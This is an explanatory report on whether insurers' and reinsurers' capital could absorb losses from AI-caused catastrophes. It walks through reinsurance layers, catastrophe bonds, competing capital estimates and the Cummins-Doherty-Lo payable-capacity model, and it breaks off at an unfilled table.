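# Insurance and reinsurance capital compared with possible losses from AI catastrophes

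## How a catastrophe loss reaches insurers' capital

Property-casualty insurers cover damage to property and legal liability for harm to other people. They pay most claims from premiums and hold a limited amount of capital for years when premiums fall short. A loss caused by artificial intelligence could be too large for insurers to pay, and a still larger one could be too large for governments. Estimating these thresholds requires comparing the loss with the money available to pay it. Insurers' total assets overstate what they have available, because they already owe much of it to people with earlier claims. Published loss figures for very large disasters can overstate what insurers would owe, because they often measure lost output that no insurer agreed to cover.

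An AI catastrophe here means a single event or a linked series of events that AI systems cause or make possible, with losses of at least several billion dollars. Lloyd's (2026), the London insurance market, lists possible AI losses in each class of policy, such as a self-driving car that makes an error and injures its driver, or an AI-controlled drinking water system that fails and makes people ill. Insurers can easily absorb one such loss, but they worry about the same fault in thousands of cars or hundreds of waterworks, or about an attacker who uses AI to hit many targets in one campaign. They use the term "accumulation" for the build-up of policies that one event could trigger together.

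### One loss and the parties who pay it

Suppose a faulty update to an AI control system wrecks machinery at 100 factories on the same day. Each factory loses $12 million in repairs and halted production, so the total is $1.2 billion. All 100 have the same insurer. Each owner bears the first $1 million of any loss (the retention, or deductible), and each policy covers up to $9 million above that (the limit). The insurer owes $9 million per factory, or $900 million, and the owners bear the remaining $300 million.

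The insurer has bought reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of their own losses. Its contracts follow a diagram in *Reinsurance Explained* by the Australian actuary Kate Bible (2025). The insurer keeps the first $10 million of losses from an event. Reinsurers cover the next $490 million in five layers, the lowest $10 million thick and the highest $300 million, so that each reinsurer can choose how likely it is to have to pay. In this example, the insurer has also arranged a catastrophe bond, whose investors cover the next $100 million. The insurer bears any loss above $600 million.

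| Who pays | Amount | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Factory owners | $100 million | The first $1 million at each factory |
| Insurer | $10 million | Its retention under the reinsurance |
| Reinsurers | $490 million | Insured losses from $10 million to $500 million |
| Bond investors | $100 million | Insured losses from $500 million to $600 million |
| Insurer | $300 million | Insured losses above all the cover it bought |
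| Factory owners | $200 million | Losses above the limits of their policies |

The insurer pays the first $10 million of the loss and then the $300 million that exceeds its reinsurance, and the second payment is the dangerous one. It bought reinsurance to limit its loss in a bad event to $10 million, but lost $310 million because the event was bigger than the cover. The same thing happened on a larger scale to insurers in Florida in 1992, when Hurricane Andrew caused $27 billion of damage. Insurers owed $15.5 billion of that, and eight insurance companies failed.

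Those figures come from *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018), a primer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It mainly covers the market that grew up after Hurricane Andrew, and its main example is a bond that American Family Mutual, a US insurer, arranged in 2010 through a special-purpose company named Mariah Re. Investors put in $100 million, which Mariah Re kept in a Treasury money market fund, and earned 6.25% a year for taking the risk. If the whole industry's losses from US thunderstorms and tornadoes passed $825 million, American Family would collect a dollar for each dollar of industry losses above that, up to $100 million. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, a modeling firm estimated the industry's losses at $836.6 million, which meant a loss of $11.6 million for the investors. The firm then reclassified one Kansas storm as metropolitan, which raised its estimate to $954.6 million, and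 the investors lost the full $100 million.

A catastrophe bond is safer than a reinsurer's promise in one way, because the bond's cash is in an account before the disaster, while a reinsurer might fail. But a bond covers fewer kinds of event. Mariah Re would have owed nothing after a software failure, so the bond in the factory example works only if its terms cover that kind of event. If a bond pays according to industry losses, as Mariah Re did, an insurer whose own losses are worse than the industry's can still receive too little. Bonds that pay on the insurer's actual losses avoid that mismatch, but they take two to three years on average to pay, compared with about three months for the other kinds, and policyholders want their money in the meantime.

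The insurer's share of the loss also depends heavily on what counts as one event. Bible's diagram includes a reinstatement, under which reinsurers restore the cover once after paying a loss, sometimes for an extra premium. Once two events have used up every layer and its reinstatement, the insurer bears the full loss from a third. Suppose the bad update struck in two waves, each causing $450 million of insured losses. If the contracts treated the waves as separate events, reinsurers would pay $440 million twice and the insurer would keep $20 million. If the contracts treated them as one event, the insurer would keep $310 million. Many plausible AI catastrophes are linked series, such as attackers exploiting one flaw over several weeks, so insurers and reinsurers would probably dispute how many events had occurred.

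Reinsurance reduces insurers' losses and also lets them sell policies that they could not carry by themselves. In an example from the Chicago Fed, an insurer that will risk at most $100 million on one client can still sell that client a $500 million policy if four reinsurers take $100 million each. Readers can therefore learn little from the policy limit alone about whose capital backs the policy.

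### Premiums, reserves and capital

Whether the factories' insurer can pay its $300 million depends on what it owns and what it already owes. Bible breaks a premium into the expected cost of small everyday claims, large single claims and natural disasters, plus the insurer's expenses and a profit margin. The disaster part is an average over many years. A hailstorm over Sydney might cost many times that average in one afternoon, and Bible notes that it would be uneconomical for an insurer to keep large idle assets for each such event. So insurers buy reinsurance and hold capital, which comes from investors who expect a return on it. Regulators set the minimum amount of capital an insurer must hold.

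An insurer's reserves are separate from its capital, which is its assets minus its liabilities. When an insurer expects to pay claims on policies it has sold, it records the expected amount as a liability, called a reserve, and holds bonds and other liquid assets to match. According to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, insurers held $1.03 trillion of reserves for losses and claims costs at the end of 2025. They also held $1.27 trillion of policyholders' surplus, the regulatory name for capital.

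Insurers need their reserves to pay for car crashes and workplace injuries that have mostly happened already, so the $2.3 trillion total of reserves and surplus is not all available for a disaster. Suppose the factories' insurer has $1 billion of assets and $750 million of reserves. Subtracting the reserves leaves $250 million of surplus. Suppose also that the year's premiums cover its $10 million retention and that the reinsurers and bond investors pay in full. The insurer can pay the remaining $300 million, but it then has $700 million of assets against $750 million of older claims and is insolvent. Using the reserves only moves the $50 million shortfall from the factories' claims to the older ones.

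Reserves are estimates, so revising them also changes insurers' capital. If claims from past years cost less than expected, the difference returns to surplus, and if they cost more, surplus shrinks. In 2025 the US industry as a whole found that it had over-reserved by $20.0 billion. But in one large category of business liability, earlier reserves were about $7.3 billion too low, according to the NAIC's breakdown. That category matters for AI because people harmed by an AI system may well sue the companies that built or used it.

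### Economic loss, insured loss and GDP at risk

In the factory example, the economic loss is $1.2 billion and the insured loss, the part that insurers owe under their policies, is $900 million. The gap is usually wider in real disasters. According to Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), the yearly survey from a large reinsurer's research arm, natural catastrophes caused $220 billion of economic losses in 2025, of which $107 billion was insured. That 49% share was the highest on the institute's records, largely because so much of the damage was in the United States, where more people have insurance. In emerging economies, 80% to 90% of such losses are typically uninsured.

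The definitions behind these figures matter more for AI than for hurricanes. Swiss Re Institute reports insured losses before reinsurance, so the figure already includes the reinsurers' share, and adding it again would count it twice. The figure excludes liability claims and life insurance. That hardly matters for a windstorm, but liability could be a large part of the losses from an AI catastrophe. Swiss Re Institute's figure for economic losses covers direct damage and the business interruption that follows from it. If the 100 factories stop shipping parts, their customers' lost sales are not counted, although they are part of the event's cost to society.

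GDP at risk is the difference between forecast economic output and the output that would remain if a scenario occurred, added up over several years. The name goes back to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In Actuarial Post's *New model by Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies for Lloyd's*, the center's "GDP@Risk" for the world's leading cities was $4.56 trillion over a decade, for many kinds of threat combined. Lloyd's (2023) and the center later modeled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years. In its glossary for this research, Lloyd's calls that lost GDP "economic loss", the phrase Swiss Re Institute uses for direct damage.

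The $3.5 trillion measures lost GDP, including output lost over several years by shops, banks and factories with no relevant policy, so it is not an estimate of what insurers would pay. Lloyd's put global cyber insurance premiums at just over $9 billion in the year before. GDP also measures output rather than wealth, so it leaves out the value of a wrecked machine, falls only by the goods the machine would have made, and rises with the work of replacing it. The $3.5 trillion also assumes that the attack happens. Lloyd's gave it roughly a 4% chance over five years, which makes the expected loss $140 billion. Working out whether insurers could survive the attack requires the insured loss, which has to be calculated from the policies, rather than either of these figures.

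Insured losses should be compared with the capital of the insurers and reinsurers that owe them. Households and companies bear the uninsured losses, except for whatever a government chooses to pay. GDP at risk is a better guide to future incomes and tax revenue than to anybody's balance sheet. A slide in the National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025) lists a "worst case" hurricane at $750 billion, with a question mark, a few lines above reinsurance capital of $750 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because primary insurers would keep part of any insured loss, reinsurers would owe only up to the limits they had sold, and the same capital has to support all their other obligations.

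### Catastrophes and cataclysms

The factories' insurer failed, but the reinsurers paid and other insurers could take over its customers. Cutler and Zeckhauser's 1999 chapter, *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, calls this kind of event a catastrophe, meaning one that threatens single insurers with insolvency but is too small to upset the whole market. Reinsurance handles catastrophes well because it spreads one company's concentrated loss over many. A cataclysm, in their terms, strains the capital of the worldwide insurance and reinsurance industry, which they loosely call its "reserves". An AI disaster could be either, depending on its size and on who had insured it.

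Cutler and Zeckhauser set the threshold for a cataclysm at $5 billion of insured losses, a number they called arbitrary. The Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 cost insurers $40 billion, eight times as much, yet US policyholders' surplus ended that year 11.9% higher. A footnote in their chapter gives a more durable definition, under which a loss is cataclysmic when it is large relative to the insurance pool for that category of risk. This seems the better test for AI, because a specialist market can run out of money, or its insurers can withdraw cover, while the wider industry still has ample capital. Cutler and Zeckhauser recount that insurers and reinsurers immediately stopped covering terrorism after terrorist bombings in London in 1992, although the industry still had plenty of capital.

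Cataclysms can arise in two ways. A single-event cataclysm is an enormous disaster, such as an earthquake under Tokyo or San Francisco. A common-risk cataclysm is a fairly small adverse change in a risk that many people share, which can produce enough ordinary claims to overwhelm insurers. Examples include a shift in climate that makes hurricanes more frequent but no more severe, and a rise in what courts award for the same injury.

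AI could plausibly produce both kinds of loss. A failure that stops hospitals and ports on the same morning would be a single event, and insurers would at least know that it had happened. A common-risk loss could arise if courts gradually came to hold companies liable for a type of bad advice that AI systems had given to millions of people. Insurers would have sold the relevant policies years earlier, at prices that didn't account for this liability. Cutler and Zeckhauser distinguish risks with known odds from uncertainty, where insurers know the events but not the odds, and from ignorance, where even the events are ill-defined. They put changes in liability law under ignorance, and they found insurers extremely reluctant to knowingly cover anything in that category. Insurers can also cover it unknowingly, under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI.

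Property losses would reach insurers' capital faster than liability losses. Cutler and Zeckhauser tabulated what US insurers paid within nine years on losses incurred in 1986. For policies on homes, farms and commercial property, insurers had paid 75% of the nine-year total by the end of the following year. For products liability policies that cover harm done in the policy year, whenever the lawsuit comes, they had paid 9% by then and 74% after five years. Slower payment gives an insurer longer to raise money, but during those years it sells new policies against a surplus figure that may be too high.

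## Counting the capital of insurers and reinsurers

US insurers' capital is the easiest to count because they file accounts with state regulators. Their surplus grew from $734 billion in 2016 to $1.27 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the NAIC. Verisk, a data company, and APCIA, an insurers' trade association, estimate that it reached $1.30 trillion by mid-2026 (Verisk, 2026).

Verisk's total covers private insurers based in the United States, including reinsurers and the US subsidiaries of foreign groups. It leaves out foreign insurers, the federal flood insurance program and state funds for workers' compensation. For example, if a London insurer or its US subsidiary sells a policy to a factory in Ohio, the total includes the capital behind that policy only if the subsidiary sold it.

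There seems to be no equivalent total for the whole world. The IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report 2025* (2025) covers reinsurers' capital in a separate chapter, but the worldwide totals in circulation for property-casualty insurers as a whole are of premiums. Premiums are a poor substitute because converting them to capital requires a ratio that holds across countries. US insurers wrote 77 cents of net premiums in 2025 for each dollar of surplus, and applying that ratio worldwide would assume that insurers in Germany or Japan, which follow different accounting rules, hold as much capital per dollar of premiums as American ones do. It is safer to say only that the world total exceeds $1.3 trillion by an unknown amount.

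### Three estimates of reinsurance capital

Worldwide estimates of reinsurance capital differ by more than $100 billion. Gallagher Re (2026), a reinsurance broker, put the total at $688 billion in mid-2026. Aon, a rival broker, put it at $790 billion as of March 31 in *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), its report on the mid-2026 contract renewals. Aon's estimate for June 30 is $800 billion, according to Wells (2026) in *Aon sees ‘more flexible’ reinsurance market in 2027 as capital hits $800bn*.

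One of the lower estimates comes from the rating agency AM Best and a third broker, Guy Carpenter. AM Best estimates the capital of traditional reinsurers, and Guy Carpenter estimates alternative capital, which is investors' money that backs reinsurance directly (AM Best, *Momentum Remains for Dedicated Reinsurance Capital Beyond Market Peak*, 2025). They put the total at $663 billion at the end of 2025 and project $705 billion for the end of 2026 (Mixides, *Dedicated reinsurance capital expected to hit record $705bn in 2026*, 2026).

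The figures differ partly because they are for different dates. All of these firms published a figure for the end of 2025, which allows a fairer comparison. Gallagher Re (2026) gave $648 billion.

| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Traditional capital | Alternative capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aon | $649 billion | $136 billion | $785 billion |
| AM Best and Guy Carpenter | $540 billion | $123 billion | $663 billion |
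| Gallagher Re | $513 billion | $135 billion | $648 billion |

The highest and lowest figures for traditional capital are $136 billion apart, compared with $13 billion for alternative capital, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how to count ordinary reinsurance companies.

Reinsurance capital is hard to count because reinsurers also do other business. Mixides reports that the leading groups now commonly sell primary insurance, meaning policies for households and businesses, alongside reinsurance. Suppose such a group has $40 billion of equity and needs $10 billion of it for its primary business. Aon adds up the equity that companies report in their financial statements, so it would presumably count the full $40 billion. Aon's *Q3 Global Reinsurance Trends* (2021) calls its total a "broad measure of the capital available for insurers to trade risk". AM Best and Gallagher Re estimate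 "dedicated" capital, the part that supports reinsurance, which in this example would be $30 billion. The split requires judgment because the same dollar of equity backs both businesses until a claim arrives. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) describes Aon's measure as wider than Gallagher Re's and not directly comparable with it.

The gap already existed in 2021, when Aon's total was $660 billion and AM Best expected about $532 billion for the year (Sheehan 2021, *Aon estimates global reinsurer capital at $660bn*). AM Best's projection was too low, since Guy Carpenter's *Profitability Continues to Drive Growth in Dedicated Reinsurance Capital* later listed $571 billion for 2021. AM Best's projection of $649 billion for 2025 was also too low. The $705 billion for the end of 2026 is another forecast, and earlier ones missed by tens of billions.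 A very large disaster before then would make it far too high.

Alternative capital has grown faster than the rest. By mid-2026 it had reached $147 billion by Gallagher Re's count. Aon's figure was $144.5 billion, according to *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Catastrophe bonds make up about $66 billion of alternative capital. Much of the remainder is in sidecars, through which investors take a share of a reinsurer's premiums and losses, and in reinsurance contracts that investors back with collateral. Aon measures all of this by limit, the most that can be paid out, and adds it to reinsurers' equity, so its total mixes two measures. Limit is a reasonable measure for a catastrophe bond because the full amount is already held in cash, but a reinsurer's equity is not a limit on what it may have to pay. North American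 hurricanes still dominate the bonds' expected losses, so much of this money would not cover losses from a software failure.

### Why Gallagher Re's total fell from $805 billion to $648 billion

Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report Results for Half Year 2025* (2025) put reinsurers' capital at $805 billion in the middle of 2025, and the firm's next full report put it at $648 billion at the end of that year. The headline figure fell by $157 billion because Gallagher Re had changed what it counted. Reinsurers had one of their most profitable years on record in 2025.

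The older series was consistent for some time. *Total reinsurance capital reached new high of $769bn in 2024* (Gallin, 2025) gives the total for the end of 2024 as $769 billion. The next total, $805 billion, included $660 billion in the companies of Gallagher Re's index and $118 billion of alternative capital, according to *Global reinsurance capital rises to new high of $805bn* (Gallin, 2025). That leaves $27 billion for other reinsurers. In January 2026, Gallagher Re was still projecting $838 billion for the end of 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher sees January 2026 renewals tilt toward cedants on pricing and structure*.

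Four months later the actual figure was $648 billion, which Gallagher Re described as an 11% increase on 2024. That increase implies a 2024 figure of about $584 billion, $185 billion less than the firm had published a year earlier for the same date. The shortfall from the projection was entirely in traditional capital, which was $513 billion instead of the projected $710 billion. Alternative capital was $7 billion above the projection.

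Gallagher Re's summary of the new figures gives no reason for the change. Either the firm dropped some companies, or it now counts less of their capital. It may have dropped National Indemnity, a very large insurer in Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway group, which it tracked in mid-2025 according to City AM's *Gallagher Re* (2025). The 2026 reports measure profitability with a new composite of large Bermudian reinsurers and the four biggest European ones, which excludes National Indemnity. But this is only a guess, because the capital total may cover a different group of companies.

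The two series should not be joined. Growth rates within each are usable, but the drop between them is not evidence of a change in reinsurers' ability to pay. A misprint in the new summary also has alternative capital rising "from" $21 billion to $135 billion in 2025. It rose by $21 billion, as Artemis' *Non-life alternative reinsurance capital growth of $21bn “historic” in 2025* (2026) correctly reports.

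### Adding totals that overlap

Much of Aon's $800 billion may already be included in the $1.30 trillion of US surplus, so adding the two to get $2.1 trillion for the industry could count the same capital twice. For example, a German reinsurance group might have $30 billion of equity, of which $8 billion is the surplus of its US subsidiary. Verisk would count the $8 billion because the subsidiary is a US insurer, and Aon would count it as part of the group's $30 billion.

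The NAIC counts 21 US companies whose main business is reinsurance, with a combined surplus of $66.5 billion. Any of these that belong to groups in Aon's count appear in both totals. Those groups' US primary insurers also appear in both, and reinsurers have been expanding in primary insurance, so the overlap could be much larger than $66.5 billion.

Alternative capital can be added to US surplus with little double counting, because most of it sits in separate vehicles rather than on insurers' balance sheets. US surplus plus Aon's figure of $144.5 billion for alternative capital comes to about $1.44 trillion. Some of the alternative capital covers disasters outside the United States, and all of it pays out only under the terms of particular contracts.

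Double counting can also happen within one country. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of surplus, including shares worth $4 billion in a smaller insurer that it owns outright. The smaller company reports its own surplus of $4 billion. Adding the two filings gives $14 billion, although the pair could lose only $10 billion before both ran out of capital. Regulators call this stacking, and the NAIC removes it from its total. Anyone who adds up company filings has to do the same. The correction can be large, because shares in affiliated companies were 15% of US insurers' cash and investments at the end of 2025.

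Reinsurance premiums have the same problem on a larger scale. US insurers received $897.8 billion of reinsurance premiums in 2025, but 88.9% of that came from other companies in their own groups. Only about $100 billion was business between separate groups, so using the full figure as the size of the US reinsurance market would overstate it ninefold.

These totals should also exclude life insurers' capital, which backs annuities and death benefits, usually in separate companies, and can't pay for damaged machinery. In a disaster that killed many people, life insurers would need that capital for their own claims. The US surplus totals exclude life insurers. Aon's total probably includes some capital behind life business, because the large European groups reinsure lives as well as property and report one equity figure for everything. Gallagher Re's figure for alternative capital leaves out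 investors' money that backs life, accident, health and mortgage risks.

### How much of the surplus belongs to a few companies

Even in a total without double counting, each company's capital generally covers only its own obligations. When the factories' insurer in the earlier example failed, its customers could not draw on its competitors' surplus, except through any levies that states impose to pay part of a failed insurer's claims. The distribution of capital among companies therefore matters as much as the total.

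Neither the NAIC nor Verisk breaks its total down by company, but one insurer seems to hold a substantial share. US insurers realized capital gains of $79.8 billion in 2024 and $22.7 billion in 2025, compared with $1.6 billion in 2022. The NAIC reports that one large insurer, which it does not name, heavily influenced the 2024 and 2025 figures by selling stock and other assets. The insurer is probably Berkshire Hathaway's National Indemnity, which was selling part of its stake in Apple at the time, according to City AM.

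Suppose one large insurer held $250 billion of the $1.30 trillion in capital and had excluded AI losses from all its policies. The capital exposed to an AI catastrophe would then be at most $1.05 trillion, and less if other insurers had also excluded AI losses. If the large insurer had instead reinsured its competitors against such losses, they could claim on its capital, but only up to the limits they had bought.

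Reinsurance between US groups is also concentrated. The 21 specialist reinsurers hold about 5% of the industry's surplus but write 51.5% of this reinsurance. Companies that are mainly primary insurers write the rest, and their surplus also has to support their own customers' policies.

### Profits, markets and exchange rates

These totals have mostly been rising, mainly because of profits. US insurers earned $150.6 billion in 2025 and gained another $47.5 billion on investments they had not sold. Paying $5.7 billion in dividends to policyholders left $192 billion, but surplus rose by only $134 billion. Dividends to shareholders and parent companies presumably account for most of the $58 billion difference.

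Reinsurers also paid out 51% of their net earnings to owners through dividends and share buybacks in 2025, up from 46% the year before, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). Retained earnings still made up nearly half of the increase in reinsurance groups' capital. Owners tend to withdraw money when a company has more than it can profitably use. The amount of capital therefore depends on how much cover customers will pay for, and there is no reason to expect it to keep pace with the worst disaster AI could cause.

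Investment losses can undo several years of this growth. Aon's total fell from $675 billion to $575 billion in 2022, mainly because of unrealized losses on investments, according to *Task Force on Homeowners and Commercial Property Insurance* (Abbe, 2025). US insurers' surplus fell by $77 billion that year even though they made a profit. By the end of 2023, Aon's total was back to $670 billion. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the first quarter of 2026, when war with Iran pushed down bond and share prices. Reinsurers earned an annualized 14.1% on their equity that quarter, but their total reported equity didn't grow.

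An AI catastrophe could easily hit financial markets as well as cause large claims, which is a problem for any comparison of insurers' capital with AI losses. Shares in unaffiliated companies make up 18% of US insurers' cash and investments, so if the same event made the stock market fall, insurers would start paying claims with less capital than their last accounts showed.

Exchange rates affect the worldwide figures, which are in dollars. Munich Re's capital grew by 5% in euros in 2025, but the stronger euro added about 13% to the dollar figures of companies that report in euros (Wells, 2026, *76% of reinsurers delivered double-digit capital growth in 2025*). In the first half of 2015, a stronger dollar cut Aon's total for global reinsurers' capital by 2% while the underlying capital was flat (Insurance Journal, 2015, *Global Reinsurers’ Capital Remains Stable on Underlying Basis*). A dollar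 gain from a stronger euro lets a reinsurer pay more in dollar claims for as long as the exchange rate holds, but does not make it safer if it owes its claims in euros.

### What each total can be compared with

The totals below overlap, so adding them together would count some capital twice. They also include money that insurers could not actually pay out.

| Total | Includes | Excludes | Compare it with |
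|---|---|---|---|
| US surplus: $1.30 trillion, mid-2026 (Verisk) | Private US insurers and reinsurers, including foreign-owned ones | Foreign insurers, the federal flood program, state workers' compensation funds | Losses that US insurers would bear after collecting on their reinsurance |
| US surplus: $1.27 trillion, end of 2025 (NAIC) | US property-casualty insurers, with stacking removed | Life insurers; title insurers, which have $5.8 billion of their own | The same losses, and earlier years in the same series |
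| Dedicated reinsurance capital: $688 billion, mid-2026 (Gallagher Re) | Traditional reinsurance capital and non-life alternative capital | Alternative capital for life, accident, health and mortgage risks | Reinsurers' share of worldwide insured losses; not the firm's $805 billion for 2025 |
| Dedicated reinsurance capital: $663 billion, end of 2025 (Mixides) | Traditional and alternative capital that supports reinsurance | Capital for reinsurance groups' other business, as far as the estimate can separate it | Reinsurers' share of worldwide insured losses |
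| Global reinsurer capital: $800 billion, mid-2026 (Wells) | Reinsurers' reported equity, plus the limits that investors back | Insurers outside the reinsurance business | Aon's own earlier totals; only loosely with reinsurers' losses, because some of the equity backs other business |
| Alternative capital: $144.5 billion, mid-2026 (Jimenez-Sanchez) | Catastrophe bonds, sidecars and other reinsurance that investors back | Reinsurers' own equity | Losses from the events that the contracts cover |

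## Estimating how much of the capital could be paid out

An industry with $1 trillion of capital could pay a $1 trillion loss only if every insurer's share of the loss matched its share of the capital. In practice, some insurers would owe more than they have and fail, while others would owe little and keep most of their capital. Insurers' payable capacity, the amount they could pay for an industry loss of a given size, is therefore smaller than their total capital and depends on which companies sold the affected policies.

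Suppose insurers A and B each have $50 billion of capital, and a disaster causes $80 billion of insured losses. If each owes $40 billion, policyholders are paid in full. If A owes $70 billion and B owes $10 billion, A pays out its $50 billion and fails, while B pays its $10 billion. Policyholders then receive only $60 billion, and A's customers lose $20 billion even though B still has $40 billion.

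### Borch's benchmark

A and B could have avoided the shortfall by reinsuring half of each other's policies before the disaster. Each would then have owed $40 billion, no matter whose customers suffered the damage. The Norwegian economist Karl Borch worked out the general form of this arrangement and restated it in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums* (1985). In his account, insurers have shared risk efficiently when no company can gain without another losing, and each company's outcome then depends only on the total for the whole market. The companies split each extra dollar of loss in proportion to their risk tolerance, a measure of their willingness to bear risk. Three insurers with risk tolerances of 5, 3 and 2 would bear 50, 30 and 20 cents of each extra dollar.

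In *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?* (first circulated in 1999 and published in 2002), Cummins, Doherty and Lo used this result to define a benchmark for how much the industry could pay. At the benchmark, the industry pays every claim until it has used up all its premiums and capital, as a single company would. Their condition for reaching it is that each insurer's losses, after reinsurance, are perfectly correlated with the industry's losses.

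Even if insurers' losses are perfectly correlated, they may be unable to fully pay a loss smaller than their combined capital unless each insurer's share of the loss is proportional to its capital. Suppose one insurer has $80 billion, another has $20 billion, and they always split losses equally, so their losses are perfectly correlated. Each would owe $40 billion of an $80 billion loss, but the smaller insurer could pay only $20 billion, so together they would pay $60 billion.

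Real insurers are far from the benchmark, partly because pooling is expensive. *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses* (Dionne and Desjardins, 2022) reports that in the ten years before the 2002 study, reinsurance cost on average 65% more than the losses it was expected to cover. Many insurers are also small or sell in only a few states. *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (Borch, 1962) showed that even without these costs, trading at market prices would not generally produce the efficient split, so the companies would have to negotiate it.

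Borch's result also requires all the companies to agree on the probabilities. Insurers roughly agree about hurricanes, which they have modeled for decades, but two insurers could easily disagree tenfold about the chance that an AI system disables a thousand factories. The more worried insurer would want to transfer its AI policies at a price the other might accept. Such trades could concentrate AI risk in the most optimistic companies.

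### The response function

Cummins, Doherty and Lo measured the distance from the benchmark with a response function, which gives each insurer's expected payout at a given level of industry-wide losses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L | The industry's total losses in the year | The analyst chooses it |
| μ and σ | The expected value and standard deviation of the industry's losses | Past industry totals |
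| μᵢ and σᵢ | The expected value and standard deviation of insurer i's losses | The insurer's past losses |
| ρᵢ | The correlation between insurer i's losses and the industry's | Both sets of past losses |
| Qᵢ | Insurer i's capital | Its latest accounts |
| Aᵢ | Everything insurer i can pay with, equal to μᵢ + Qᵢ | The rows above |

The sum for Aᵢ assumes that premiums exactly cover expected losses, so that capital has to pay only for the unexpected part.

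The calculation starts with insurer i's likely losses, given the industry's:

mᵢ = μᵢ + ρᵢ (σᵢ / σ) (L − μ)

The factor ρᵢσᵢ/σ is the insurer's share of each extra dollar of industry losses. Across all the insurers that make up the industry total, these shares add up to 1, so the formula assigns the entire catastrophe to somebody. The insurer's actual losses could differ from mᵢ, and their standard deviation around it is

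sᵢ = σᵢ √(1 − ρᵢ²)

Cummins and colleagues assume that losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If N is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and n is the height of the curve there, the insurer's expected payment is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ [1 − N(Cᵢ)] + mᵢ N(Cᵢ) − sᵢ n(Cᵢ), where Cᵢ = (Aᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Cᵢ measures the insurer's safety margin in standard deviations, and N(Cᵢ) is the probability that it can pay in full. The Aᵢ term covers the outcomes in which the insurer fails and pays out everything it has. The other two terms cover the outcomes in which it survives, with a deduction because losses are milder in those outcomes. Summing Rᵢ over all insurers gives the industry's payable capacity at loss level L.

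Suppose an insurer with many customers on one stretch of coast expects $4 billion of losses a year and has $5.5 billion of capital, so Aᵢ is $9.5 billion. If σᵢ is $2.5 billion, ρᵢ is 0.8 and σ is $50 billion, each extra dollar of industry losses adds 4 cents to the insurer's expected losses, and sᵢ is $1.5 billion. If the industry loses $100 billion more than expected, the insurer's expected losses rise to $8 billion. That leaves a safety margin of $1.5 billion, or one standard deviation, so the insurer has an 84% chance of paying in full, and its expected payment is $7.88 billion. If the industry loses $200 billion more than expected, the insurer's expected losses rise to $12 billion and it will almost certainly fail. Its expected payment is then $9.47 billion, or 79% of what it owes.

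For a given industry loss, the formula generally gives higher payments when insurers' losses are more closely correlated with the industry's, because the losses are then spread more evenly among insurers. It gives lower payments when individual insurers' losses are more volatile.

Cummins and colleagues estimated from 1997 accounts that US insurers could pay at least 92.8% of a $100 billion catastrophe. With 1991 capital, before Hurricane Andrew, the figure was 79.6%. They also tested a Florida hurricane on a sample of insurers from that state, and the 1997 figure was lower, at 89.7%.

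### Results for US insurers in 2023

A newer paper, *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses in 2024* (Desjardins and Dionne, 2025), repeats the estimate with data up to 2023. Its main sample has 1,445 companies that reported positive losses and capital in each year of a ten-year period. These are 82% of the US companies in the database and hold 98% of the capital, $1.21 trillion out of $1.23 trillion.

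The study uses net losses, meaning an insurer's losses on its own policies, plus losses it has reinsured for others, minus losses it has passed on to reinsurers. In the factory example, the insurer owed $900 million, but reinsurers covered $490 million of that, which would not appear in the insurer's net losses. The study's loss figures for catastrophes are therefore smaller than the insured losses a newspaper would report for the same events.

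Insurers' losses also grow in most years, because prices rise and companies sell more policies. Two insurers that grow at the same time look correlated even if no disaster hits both. Desjardins and Dionne therefore fit a straight line to each insurer's losses over time and calculate the correlations from the deviations around it. This detrending lowers the average correlation with industry losses from 0.55 to 0.36, and the average standard deviation from $81 million to $37 million. It also lowers the estimated payments, because the effect of lower correlations outweighs the effect of lower volatility.

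The table gives their detrended results for all companies in the main sample.

| Catastrophe loss | Share paid, 1997 | Share paid, 2020 | Share paid, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 93.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| $200 billion | 81.3% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| $300 billion | 70.9% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| $400 billion | 62.2% | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| $500 billion | not given | 82.7% | 89.6% |
| $600 billion | not given | 77.1% | 86.5% |

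Desjardins and Dionne describe these percentages as the shares of a catastrophe loss that insurers could pay, but they calculate each one over all of the year's losses. This makes the unpaid part of the catastrophe look smaller. For 2023 they start from $660 billion, which represents all claims in an ordinary year, including those for car crashes, house fires and lawsuits. A $200 billion catastrophe brings the total to $860 billion, and insurers pay 98.2% of that. The unpaid 1.8% is $15 billion, or 7.7% of the catastrophe loss.

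The paper's results table stops at $600 billion, and the text gives conflicting figures for larger catastrophes. In one passage, insurers pay 78.8% of total losses of $1,460 billion, which corresponds to an $800 billion catastrophe. In another, they pay 78.8% after a $700 billion catastrophe and 74.4% after an $800 billion one. The 78.8% must belong to the $800 billion catastrophe, because applying it to the $700 billion one would make total payments fall as the catastrophe grew, and the paper describes them as rising. Insurers would then pay $1,090 billion after a $600 billion catastrophe (86.5% of $1,260 billion) but only $1,072 billion after a $700 billion one (78.8% of $1,360 billion).

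The table below gives the 2023 results in dollars, with that correction. The last column shows how much insurers pay beyond the $660 billion they pay in an ordinary year, which comes out of their capital.

| Catastrophe loss | All claims that year | Paid | Unpaid | Paid beyond an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
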